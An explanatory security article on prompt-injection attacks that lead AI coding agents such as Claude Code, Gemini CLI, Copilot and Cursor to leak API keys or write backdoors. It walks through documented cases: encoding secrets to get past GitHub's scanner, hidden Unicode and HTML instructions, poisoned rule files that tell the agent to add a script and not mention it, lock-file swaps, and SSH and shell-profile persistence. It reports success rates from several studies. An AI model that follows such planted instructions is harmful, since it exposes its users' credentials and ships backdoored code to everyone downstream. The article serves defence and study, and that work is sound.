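# Preventing AI coding agents from being made to write backdoors or leak API keys and environment variables

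## What can an attacker gain from an agent that runs commands?

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it act on a computer. It runs commands, edits files and contacts other services to finish a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Developers use them on their own machines and in automated jobs that run without anyone watching.

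An agent usually works with the permissions of whoever started it, so an attacker who can steer the agent can use those permissions. Security researchers call this coercing the agent. The attacker may want a secret, which is any value that grants access, such as a password or an API key (the string a program sends to a service to show that it is authorized). The attacker may also want a backdoor, which is code or configuration that provides access or a hidden capability the owner did not approve. *MCP Safety Audit* (Radosevich and Halloran, 2025) lists credential theft and malicious code execution among the attacks that agents' tools make possible.

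### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent handles a request. A program called the harness builds a prompt, the text that the model receives, from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's request. The model answers with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, read or write a file, or contact a service. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model answers with a message instead of a tool call.

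An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the error, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives this example and states that the agent can run any command the user could. Many harnesses extend the agent's reach further through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data through programs called servers.

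The model only produces text. The harness, which is ordinary software, turns some of that text into actions, so every command the model requests passes through the harness before it runs. Defences that do not depend on the model's judgement operate in the harness or at a later stage.

The agent adds whatever a command prints to the next prompt, which goes to the model provider's servers unless the model runs locally. Claude Code also saves every message and tool result in a plain-text file on the user's disk. If a command prints a password, the password can end up in both places even without an attack.

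### Where the keys are, and why a copy is enough

An environment variable is a named value that a running program holds, written in the form name=value. According to the Linux manual's *environ(7)* page, a child process, meaning a program that another program starts, inherits a copy of its parent's environment variables. A developer can therefore set a key once in a terminal, and every program launched from that terminal will have it. The agent's commands inherit the key too, because the terminal starts the harness and the harness starts the commands. Each command gets all the variables unless somebody has arranged otherwise. Bolin (2025), in the notes to a change in Codex's code, pointed out that every shell command had been receiving the OpenAI API key that Codex uses to reach its model, and added a setting to control what commands inherit.

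Environment variables that a developer sets in a terminal last only as long as the session, so developers commonly keep them in the project folder, in a text file named .env that the application loads when it starts. eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) traces the habit to the "12 Factor App", a set of rules for building web software that includes keeping configuration in the environment. OpenAI's early instructions for Codex offered the .env file as one place for the API key, which would put the agent's own key in the folder where the agent works.

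A written instruction not to read the .env file may not stop an agent from reading it. The same blog post describes a colleague who used AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, to tell Claude not to read the .env file. Claude read it anyway. This is one anecdote and involved no attacker, but any rule in AGENTS.md could fail the same way, because it enters the prompt as text, which influences a model without binding it. A rule that the user only types into the conversation can be lost altogether. Claude Code summarizes long sessions, and Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation, so it recommends keeping lasting rules in the standing file. For cloud sessions, Anthropic advises users to keep keys out of the environment settings, because there is no dedicated store for secrets and everyone who uses the same cloud environment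 can read the values. Any command that Claude runs there can read them too.

A stolen key is valuable because most services require nothing else for access. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for a common type of access token, defines a "bearer token" as one that anyone holding it can use in the same way, without proving possession of a further cryptographic key. Ordinary API keys work the same way, as does a database password wherever the database accepts the connection. An attacker who copies a key or password can use it from a different machine until it expires or somebody revokes it, while the owner's copy keeps working.

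### Backdoors in the machine and in the product

An agent that can edit system files can create a backdoor into the computer by adding a login for the attacker or setting the attacker's program to run after every restart. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with hidden instructions. The coding assistants created user accounts, changed authentication settings and installed scheduled jobs that would preserve the attacker's access.

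Other backdoors hide in the software that the agent is helping to build. A login check might accept an extra password, or the project might gain a new dependency (a package of other people's code) that contains malicious code. Gumbley and Ryan explain in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that this kind is the more far-reaching of the two because developers put components directly into production systems, so malicious code that enters through their work can spread to everything downstream. The backdoor also remains in the software after the computer where the agent wrote it is gone. The agent needs little access to plant one. Liu and colleagues found that removing direct terminal access did not fully solve the problem, since the agent could write the harmful call into a source file that the developer would later run.

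### Whose instructions?

The simplest attack is a direct malicious request, in which someone who can type to the agent tells it to print a key or plant a backdoor. That person might be a dishonest user or a passer-by at an unlocked laptop. The added risk is limited because they could often have run the command without the agent.

Indirect prompt injection removes the limit. The attacker writes instructions into material that the agent will read during normal work, such as a bug report, a web page or a source file, and the model follows them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the system does so.

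David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and his December 2025 post explains why this is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instruction and the stranger's sentence as part of one sequence of tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text) and predicts the next token.

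Harnesses do label the text they give the model. Codex gives each message in the initial prompt a role, which Bolin lists in order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Tool results have their own type. These labels probably help, and developers train models to respect them. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the text they describe, and the model has only learned to give them weight. David C regards all these methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one, and expects that prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has. Even if no method can guarantee protection, how often a well-trained model will be fooled still has to be measured.

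### The confused deputy

David C suggests that a much older problem is a better comparison. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code so that a machine can run it, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics on its use. Users could also name a file in which the compiler would put debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

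According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to keep them apart. No single line of its code was wrong. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because other sensitive files were stored beside it and more might be added. Each repair added to the system's rules on when a program could open a file, and Hardy eventually counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them. He favoured using a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and so could pass on only rights they already had.

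An agent that reads a stranger's text while holding its owner's keys is a potential confused deputy, like the compiler. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and so focuses on limiting what a confused one can do. David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

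### A running example

Suppose a small team maintains a public project on GitHub, the code-hosting service. A stranger opens an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, and writes that the program crashes on certain dates. This triggers the team's continuous integration (CI) workflow, an automated job that starts when somebody submits code or an issue. The job starts an agent on a virtual machine with instructions to read the issue, fix the bug, run the tests and push the result to the repository. The job's environment variables contain three secrets.

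| Secret | Why the job holds it | What a thief could do | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | The harness queries the model with it | Use the model at the team's expense | When the team revokes it |
| Repository token with write access | The agent pushes its fix with it | Change the code in this one repository | When the job ends |
| Database password | The tests connect to a database with it | Read or alter the data, if the database accepts the connection | When the team changes it |

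According to GitHub's *Authentication in a workflow*, the token covers only the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes or after 24 hours at most. These limits make the token less useful to steal, but an attacker can still get the agent to make the unwanted change while the job is running. The team can narrow the token's permissions in the workflow file. Leaving the token out of the file offers limited protection, because actions, the ready-made components of a workflow, can access it even when the workflow does not pass it to them.

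With no further protection, the agent can read nearly everything on the machine. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the parts of a job share a single "trust domain" by default, and that every process can see the environment variables and configuration files that hold keys. The agent can also read logs and the operating system's records of running programs. It can write to any file in the project, including the tests and the list of dependencies, and use the token to push those changes to the repository. It can contact the model provider, the database, any connected MCP servers and any address on the internet. Even with the internet cut off, GitHub notes, an agent can leak a secret by encoding it in a public comment or issue on the project's own page.

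Workflows of this general kind are common. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the security company Wiz, found Anthropic's ready-made component in over 12,000 public workflows and Google's in over 1,000. Not all of them will act on a stranger's text. Wiz's two priorities are controlling who supplies the input and limiting the damage once an injection succeeds. In the example, though, letting only team members start the job would not be enough, because the stranger's words would still reach the model. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that researchers from the firm Novee showed how a single untrusted issue could compromise workflows built on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

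### Where a defence can act

Now suppose the stranger's issue contains hidden instructions. The first obstacle is the model, which may ignore them because of its training or a classifier that screens its inputs and outputs. If the model follows them, it will emit a tool call. The permission layer, a set of rules and checks outside the model, can then refuse the call or ask a person to approve it.

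A command may run inside a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, processes and network addresses it can reach. In Codex, OpenAI separates the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask for permission. A sandbox's coverage is worth checking, because the one in Codex applies to the harness's own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

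The team can also change where the secrets are. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes them available while it sets up the machine and removes them before the agent starts. GitHub's newer system for running agents keeps the model's key in a separate proxy that the agent sends its queries through. The last safeguard is a review of what the agent wrote. GitHub's system holds back the agent's changes until the agent has exited and releases them only after automatic checks.

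These defences work better against password theft than against backdoors. The agent can leak the database password only if it can read it and send it out. A sandbox or storing the password elsewhere can remove one of those abilities without anyone having to judge what the stranger meant. To add a backdoor to the date-handling code, the agent only needs to edit that code, which is what the team asked it to do. Rules about files or network addresses can't distinguish the bad edit from the good one, so the team has to rely on the model not to write the backdoor and on review to catch it if it does.

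## How are agents led to read keys and send them out?

Stealing the database password in the bug-report example takes four steps. The stranger's text has to reach the agent, and the agent has to read the password. If a filter is looking for secrets, the password has to be in a form the filter doesn't recognise. Then it has to leave through a channel the team allows. The defender can stop the theft by blocking any one of these steps.

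| Step | In the example | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text reaches the agent | The issue starts the job and its text enters the prompt | Rules on who and what may start the job; a model that ignores the planted instructions |
| The agent reads a secret | A command prints the environment variables | Keeping the secret out of the job; a sandbox; permission rules on commands |
| The secret gets past filters | The agent encodes the password | A scanner that also decodes what it checks |
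| The secret leaves | The agent posts it in a public comment | Network limits; holding back comments and commits until something has checked them |

The third step looks like the worst place to try to stop the attack, because text can be rewritten in endless ways and a scanner detects only some of them. If there is no filter, the attacker can skip this step.

### The routes in

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, which they left unnamed because they were still reporting the flaws to the vendors. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, and studied the agents' code where they could. Each agent had at least one flaw that let an outsider feed it instructions. These flaws fall into four groups, which differ mainly in how much the attacker has to control beforehand.

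Web pages require the least work from an attacker, who publishes something and waits for an agent to fetch it, find it in a search or open it in a browser tool. Issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and bug reports from strangers belong in the same category.

Attackers can also put instructions in files. An attacker might, for example, control one third-party module in an otherwise legitimate project. Three of the agents automatically sent the model whatever file the user was viewing, while the others had to call a tool to read it. File names can carry instructions too. Three agents always included a listing of the project's folders in the prompt, so a malicious name could reach the model without anyone opening the file.

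When a developer downloads a project that an attacker prepared, the attacker can control the whole workspace, including rule files such as AGENTS.md. All eight agents kept these files inside the workspace, and seven loaded them without notifying the user. Rule files give an attacker more influence than a web page does, because the harness presents their text to the model as instructions to follow. Attackers have also used poisoned projects outside the laboratory. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own repositories after hackers planted credential-stealing malware aimed at people who opened it in AI coding tools.

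The last route is the tool description. An MCP server supplies a short description of each of its tools, which the harness passes to the model so it knows what the tool does. A malicious server can put instructions in that description. This route is harder for the attacker because the user has to install the server first, but after that the text enters the prompt without any further action or notice.

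An attacker's text can do more harm because the agents guard the later steps poorly. Three of the eight read files outside the project without asking, which could include developers' login keys. Some could also send data out with a tool meant for fetching web pages. The agent can put a secret in the web address it requests, and if the attacker runs the server that receives the request, the attacker gets the secret. By combining such flaws, Lee and colleagues stole data from anywhere on the machine through four agents and ran commands of their choice through five, all without the user's approval.

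### How often it worked in 2025

*Takedown* showed that a complete theft was possible, but not how often an attempt would succeed. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made an early measurement of this in *Your AI, My Shell*, using an automated test they built called AIShellJack. It contains 314 payloads, pieces of text that carry an attacker's instruction. They cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do once inside a system.

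The researchers planted each payload in a coding rule file of the kind developers download and share. Their program then opened a real open-source project, prompted the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules, and logged every command the agent ran. They tested two editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both with automatic command approval switched on.

When Cursor chose the model, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five projects. On one of those projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 76.8% of the attacks in Cursor but 41.1% in Copilot, while Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. The choice of editor therefore made a large difference, and it reversed which model carried out more attacks.

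The two categories that matter most for theft are credential access and exfiltration. Credential access succeeded 68.2% of the time, over 39 payloads tried on each of the five projects. Exfiltration succeeded 55.6% of the time, but there were only nine payloads, and successes ranged from two on one project to seven on two others. The researchers tested the two categories separately, so neither rate, nor their product, measures how often a complete theft would succeed.

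The scoring was also generous, since an attack counted as a success if the agent ran a command that partly matched the intended one. However, a manual check found that the agent had fully carried out the malicious action in 89.6% of the successes. The researchers ran each test only once. They also reworded the payloads to remove terms such as "steal", reasonably assuming that a real attacker would do the same.

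In a smaller experiment with 20 payloads, successes fell to one or none when the researchers removed most of the text that made the command look like a required part of the job. The user's request made little difference. The agent found and followed the poisoned rule file even when the request didn't mention it.

These numbers describe products from the middle of 2025, and both models have since been superseded, so they are poor estimates of what would happen today. Several later tests instead checked whether an attacker could complete the theft against a product already in use. Those tests produced working demonstrations, not percentages, so they can't show whether attacks have become rarer, but they do show which defences a determined attacker got through.

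### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026), published in April 2026, describes the best-documented of these demonstrations, in which three agents that work on GitHub leaked credentials. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped Aonan Guan, a security researcher, extend the attack beyond the first agent. The name plays on "command and control", the term for the server from which an intruder directs hijacked machines. This attack needs no such server because the attacker uses GitHub both to send the instructions and to receive the stolen keys.

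Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic workflow component that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. The component copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt, started Claude with no restriction on tools, and let Claude's process inherit every environment variable. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to run a command and report the output as a security finding. Claude did so, and the component posted the result as a comment on the pull request.

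The first version of the attack printed only harmless information. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) says that Guan reported it to Anthropic in October 2025, and Anthropic asked whether the same technique could reach something more sensitive. Guan then used it to obtain the Anthropic API key and the repository's GitHub token. The theft needed only three of the four steps because there was no filter to get past.

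The output also went into the workflow's log, which few people read. Lyons notes that an attacker could afterwards delete the visible comment and restore an innocent title. A maintainer may therefore see nothing odd on the page even after a leak.

The second target was Google's Gemini CLI Action, which answers issues. Its prompt included the issue's title, body and comments. The researchers added text that was made to look like a trusted section of the prompt and gave the agent permission to share keys. Gemini then posted its own API key in a public comment. The model had mistaken the forged section for a genuine one, which is a very direct form of the weakness David C described.

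### Copilot's three protections

When a developer assigns an issue to GitHub Copilot's agent, it works on GitHub's machines and opens a pull request with its changes. It was harder to steal keys from this agent because GitHub had added three protections that operate while it runs, regardless of the model's output, but Guan got past all three.

One protection removed sensitive environment variables from the shell in which Copilot runs its commands. But the main Copilot process and the MCP server process still had the complete set, and a command in the shell could inspect both processes. Guan recovered four credentials from the MCP server process.

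Copilot next sent its changes to GitHub's secret scanner before pushing them. The scanner recognises tokens by features such as their opening characters. Because the agent had followed the injected instructions to encode the output, those features were gone and the scanner found nothing.

The remaining defense was the firewall, which let Copilot connect only to approved addresses. GitHub was one of them because Copilot has to push code there. Copilot committed the encoded output as a file in its pull request, and Guan downloaded and decoded it. A person has to review Copilot's work before it becomes part of the project, but an attacker can copy a leaked key before then, as soon as the pull request is visible.

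At least one limit on the agent's access to secrets seems to have held. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* explains that the agent doesn't receive the repository's ordinary workflow secrets, only those the team adds to a separate Copilot environment. The four credentials Guan lists appear to be ones Copilot needed to run. In the bug-report example, a database password stored only among the ordinary secrets would not have been on the machine.

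Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub's page doesn't display, so the person who assigned the issue saw only a harmless request. It is unclear how the comment reached the agent, because GitHub states in its documentation that it removes HTML comments before passing an issue on. The filter existed before Guan's report became public, since Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) described it in August 2025. Perhaps it did not cover every path by which an issue could reach Copilot. The answer matters less because Trail of Bits had found another kind of hidden text that the filter let through. Neither finding shows how much hidden text real projects contain, which requires a census of GitHub.

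### Why the trigger matters

Somebody had to assign the issue to Copilot before it would start. The other two agents can start automatically when a pull request, issue or comment arrives, so an attacker may not have to wait for anyone. Whether the attacker can steal anything depends on which event triggers the job, which is set in the workflow file.

Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the project. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that when a fork's pull request triggers the ordinary `pull_request` event, GitHub withholds the project's secrets and gives the job a read-only token. The sample configuration in Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer* uses this event, so a team that copied the sample would be fairly safe from strangers, if only because a job started from a fork would have no Claude key and the review could not run. The attack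 on this component works if the repository grants secrets to outsiders' pull requests, or if the attacker can open a pull request from inside the project.

Some teams do grant the job secrets and a token with write access, through a similar event called `pull_request_target`. GitHub considers this safe by default because the job runs the project's own code, not the stranger's. Teams lose this protection when they fetch and run the stranger's code, for instance to test it, and this mistake has caused several attacks on widely used software. GitHub advises that the job only inspect the fetched code as data.

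An agent makes that advice much harder to follow, because a language model can treat even the title of a pull request as an instruction. A job that runs none of the stranger's code can still carry out the stranger's instructions.

This limits how much GitHub's recent changes can help. Since June 2026, the standard component for fetching code has blocked the most common dangerous requests for a fork's code. GitHub (2026) acknowledges that the new check doesn't cover other events, such as a comment on an issue. The check also can't stop an attack that arrives in a title, because there is no code to fetch. GitHub also introduced a stricter default policy that blocks `pull_request_target` in public repositories without their own policy, and scheduled its enforcement for 2 December 2026.

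Neither change protects the team with the date bug, because its job starts when someone opens an issue. Issues have no restriction like the one on forks, so the job has access to its secrets no matter who wrote the text. Central rules on which people and events may start a workflow would be more useful. GitHub (2026) put these on its security roadmap in March, along with secrets that only approved workflows can receive.

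Copilot accepts work only from people with write access to the repository and ignores comments from anyone else, but the person who starts a job may not be the person who wrote the text. In Guan's attack, a trusted person assigned an issue that a stranger had written. Anthropic's recommendation that a maintainer approve workflows for all outside contributors has the same weakness. Approval should help against an odd title, which a maintainer can see, but it does little against text that the page doesn't show.

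### How the vendors responded

All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid small rewards for them. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100. It blocked the one command Guan had used to list running programs and warned in its documentation that the component "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks". Guan objects that other commands can obtain the same information, and argues that a reviewing agent should have only the tools it needs for reviewing. The warning informs users who read it, but doesn't make the component any harder to fool.

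Google paid $1,337. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, citing an update from Guan, reports that Google's fix was to add protective instructions to the prompt. The agent kept all its tools. The prompt was the one place where the attacker could also write, so whether the fix held would again depend on the model.

GitHub first closed the report, calling it a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with the filtering code from Copilot's program, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the case, paid $500 and described the exposure as a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was working to restrict.

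When Lyons reported the story, none of the three had published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the identifier that lets users and scanning tools track a known flaw. This matters because teams often pin a workflow to one version of a component. Guan knew of users still on a vulnerable version who might never hear about the flaw.

A second researcher's experience suggests that fixing one command at a time doesn't work for long. Elad Meged of Novee tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in those companies' own repositories, using the configurations they ship. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) recounts that Meged reported several flaws in Anthropic's workflow, which Anthropic paid for and patched. Each patch also showed where the new boundary lay, and so where to look next. By the last round, Meged was recovering secrets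 without contacting an outside server, writing anything or leaving a log entry.

Meged blames the way separate decisions combine to leak a key. The harness approves a command because it looks safe, and later publishes the output because that is the default. Each decision is defensible on its own. Copilot's protections failed in much the same way, since the filter, the scanner and the firewall each covered one part of the path and the attack used the gaps between them.

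In Google's case, by contrast, the harness failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set. The resulting advisory has the maximum severity score of 10. Google titled it an "Update to the Trust Model", and Meged credits the company with treating the issue as a design problem.

Guan's and Meged's attacks both targeted credentials, which a team can often move out of the agent's reach. A team can't do that when the attacker wants the material the agent works on. *GitLost*, by Levi, describes an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the newer system that keeps the model's key in a separate proxy. An outsider with no access to an organisation's private repositories could post an issue in a public one and get the agent to reveal private data. The proxy could not prevent this because the attacker didn't need the key.

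## How are agents led to write backdoors?

Planting a backdoor takes fewer steps than stealing a key. The stranger's text still has to reach the agent and the agent has to act on it, but no secret has to leave the machine. In the date-bug example, a firewall that blocked every address except GitHub wouldn't stop the attack, because the agent pushes the backdoor to the project along with the fix. Hiding the keys wouldn't stop it either, because the agent only needs permission to edit code, which it already has.

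The harm from a backdoor can also come long after the agent writes it. The team might merge the change in March and release it in June, and the attacker might first use the backdoor in September. An owner can revoke a key they suspect has leaked, but someone has to find a backdoor before removing it.

### Changing the machine

Adding one line to a file can give an attacker lasting access to a computer. SSH, the standard way to log in to a computer remotely, often uses a pair of keys instead of a password. The user keeps the private key, and the computer lists the matching public key in a file called authorized_keys. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* (2020) explains that an attacker who adds their own public key to this file can log in as that user. Changing the user's password doesn't remove the attacker's key. The hacking groups Salt Typhoon and TeamTNT have used this method. It only works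 if the attacker can reach the computer over SSH, so it suits servers better than laptops.

An attacker can also add a command to a shell start-up file. According to MITRE's *Unix Shell Configuration Modification*, people often use these files to set environment variables and create shortcuts. The shell is the program that runs the commands a user types in a terminal, and it reads the start-up file when the user logs in or opens a new terminal. The attacker's command runs each time this happens, usually with the user's permissions. The command can open a connection to the attacker, so this method also works on a laptop that accepts no incoming connections.

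Both edits look like ordinary configuration work. Installing a programming tool often means adding a line to a start-up file, and giving a colleague access to a server often means adding their key. The security company Elastic publishes alarm rules for changes to these files, and the rules need long lists of exceptions. Its *SSH Authorized Keys File Activity* rule exempts the version-control program git, the text editor vim and the configuration tools Puppet and Chef, among others. Its *Bash Shell Profile Modification* rule exempts git and package managers. Coding agents run some of these programs all the time.

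In 2025, coding agents readily edited files that attackers can use to keep access to a machine. Liu and colleagues demonstrated that a poisoned rule file could lead Copilot to run a command that changed the user's start-up file, without asking for confirmation. Agents also edited start-up files in Radosevich and Halloran's audit of MCP tools. In the larger AIShellJack test, attacks meant to preserve access succeeded 62.7% of the time in Cursor. One payload asked the agent to read the authorized_keys file and write the same contents back, supposedly to check that it could write to the file. Four of the five combinations of editor and model did so, while Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored the request. This shows that these agents would overwrite the file, but they might have been more suspicious of a request to add a stranger's key.

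This kind of backdoor would be little use against the team with the date bug, because the team's virtual machine disappears when the job ends. An attacker would do better to target the code. When Liu and colleagues told Cursor to write the malicious commands into a project's main program instead of running them, the resulting code included malicious patterns from the payload in 277 of 314 tests.

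### A real bug report with an extra requirement

An attacker can get a weakness into a product by asking for it as part of a fix. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a real bug in Astropy, an astronomy software library. The researchers kept the description of the bug, then added a made-up error message and a requirement that the fix include a helper function. The agent fixed the bug and wrote the helper, and its changes passed the project's tests. The helper runs whatever command it finds in a particular environment variable, so anyone who can set that variable can run commands through the library.

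This attack can stay within the agent's task, because a request for a helper function is ordinary maintenance work. An instruction to print a password is easier to notice when the agent is supposed to be fixing dates, because the two are unrelated, so a model has some chance of recognizing that the instruction doesn't belong.

When a user asks a model to resolve a stranger's report, the model has to decide which of the stranger's requirements are reasonable, even if it can perfectly separate the user's instructions from the stranger's text. This is a judgement about software design, and experienced programmers can get it wrong too.

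### The translation request

In August 2025, Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack on Copilot that hid instructions in an innocent request. The company built a small web application, put it on GitHub and opened an issue asking for Spanish and French translations. The issue also contained instructions that Copilot received but GitHub's page didn't display, so a maintainer would see only the translation request.

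The hidden text imitated an earlier conversation in which the user gave Copilot extra instructions and Copilot agreed to them. One instruction was to download and run a script, supposedly as a security measure that had to stay secret, and Copilot ran it.

The script changed the project's lock file, which records the exact version of each dependency and where to download it. It replaced the address of a legitimate package with that of a doctored copy. Trail of Bits had chosen translations because they plausibly require a new package, so a reviewer would expect the lock file to change. The company argues that programmers rarely review lock files and check the individual addresses even less often.

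Copilot opened a pull request that looked like a normal translation feature but contained a backdoor. Once the change was merged and the application was running, an attacker could send it commands inside web requests. Trail of Bits used the backdoor to read the computer's list of user accounts.

This was a single success against an application that the company had written itself, so we can't use it to estimate how often the attack would work. The company also didn't test its claim that a reviewer would probably miss the change. Copilot never wrote any backdoor code, so training a model to refuse to write such code might not have stopped the attack.

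Copilot had to download the script, which its firewall allowed because the script was on GitHub. A stricter firewall could have blocked this version of the attack, but not the Astropy attack, in which the agent wrote the weakness itself.

### Poisoned rule files

A malicious issue usually affects one pull request, but a malicious rule file can affect everything the agent writes afterwards. Karliner (2025) calls this attack the "Rules File Backdoor" in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*. Pillar Security, where Karliner works, demonstrated the attack on both products in March 2025.

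SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* describes a rule file that appeared only to tell the agent to follow good practice when writing web pages. The file also contained instructions in Unicode characters that people can't see but models can read. These told the agent to add an external script to every file, claimed that company policy required it for security, and forbade the agent to mention it.

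The researchers then asked Cursor for a simple web page. The page included the script, which came from a site the attacker controlled, and Cursor's reply didn't mention it. The attack also worked in Copilot. A script like this runs in the browser of everyone who visits the page, and the attacker can change what it does without touching the project again.

Once the file is in a project, it influences the agent in every later session for every team member, and it often survives when somebody forks the project. Karliner also stresses that the attack leaves no trace in the chat history. But the script was visible in the finished page, so a developer could have found it by reading the code. This example is therefore easier to catch than a changed address in a lock file.

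Cursor and GitHub both initially said that the risk was the user's responsibility. Pillar reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025, and Cursor gave this answer on 6 March. It held the same position on 8 March, after Pillar had sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub replied on 12 March, the day it received the report, that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

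On 1 May, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning should help people who look at a rule file there before using it, but it can't help a developer who copies the file from a forum. It also doesn't flag malicious instructions in ordinary text, such as those Liu and colleagues used.

### Correct patches that contain a weakness

*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a bug report can lead an agent to write a patch that fixes the bug but also introduces a security weakness. The attacker can write an issue and see the agent's patches, but can't change the project's code or tests and has no access to the model's internals. In the study, the project either merges any patch that passes its tests or has a careless reviewer. Some real projects do merge automatically, but the results provide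 little evidence about projects where somebody reads each change closely.

The researchers used SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 real bug-fixing tasks. For each task, their program kept most of the original bug report and added false evidence that the fix needed extra code, which would run only when it received a particular input chosen by the attacker. If the agent left this code out, or wrote it without connecting it to the rest of the project's code, another model revised the report and tried again, up to ten times.

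The study tested three research agents, SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and ExpeRepair, with five Claude and Gemini models, in 12 combinations. Between 71% and 91% of the correct patches contained the weakness, depending on the combination. The 91% figure is based on few patches, because it came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the bugs. The result for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet is more reliable, because that combination fixed 45% of the bugs, almost the same as without an attack. Of those fixes, 87% contained the weakness.

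These figures come from a scanner and a check that other code calls the weak function, so they don't show that an attacker could use the weakness. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote inputs by hand to try to trigger it. They succeeded with between 10% and 73% of the correct patches, depending on the combination, including 45% for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. The true rates could be higher, since the researchers couldn't try every input that might work.

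A filter for harmful language did no better than chance at telling the malicious reports from honest ones, because the reports contained no harmful language.

### Why passing the tests proves little

Chen and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a patched program that gives the right output for every input in the test suite but gives the attacker's chosen output for some other input. The tests can't detect this because they don't run the program with that other input.

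Suppose an agent repairs a login function, and the function passes tests with several correct passwords and several wrong ones. It might still accept an extra password that only the attacker knows. More tests would catch this only if one of them happened to use that password, and in a public project the attacker can read the tests before choosing the password.

Even when nobody is attacking them, agents write insecure patches that pass tests. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch in which the agent added a length check and renamed some variables, but kept the original call that ran a command in the shell. A maintainer who finds a weakness in an agent's patch may therefore be unable to tell whether it came from an attack or a mistake.

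### Do newer models resist?

Trad and colleagues reran the 2025 attack on GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and a DeepSeek model. Only 18.8% to 26.4% of attempts produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the weakness. The drop from the original results may not mean that these models resist the attack better, because the original researchers tailored each report to the agent under attack, while the rerun used the same text for every model. Trad and colleagues also had to reconstruct the reports for four of the five types of weakness, because the original release didn't include them.

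They then wrote 750 new reports, covering five types of weakness in each of 150 bug-fixing tasks. They developed the reports with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they did not later test. The average success rate was 51.7%, at least about twice as high as in the rerun. This counts all attempts, including those in which the agent failed to fix the bug. Of the patches that passed the tests, 74% to 83% contained the weakness, close to the 2025 result. The two studies share some authors, so this is not an independent replication.

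GPT-5-Mini fixed more of the bugs when it received the malicious reports (63.5%) than when it received the original ones (55.3%). Trad and colleagues suggest that the extra implementation detail in the malicious reports helped.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, the 206 reports that had fooled all three other models, and 85.4% of these attacks succeeded. They suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. This test can't establish that, because it used only the most effective reports.

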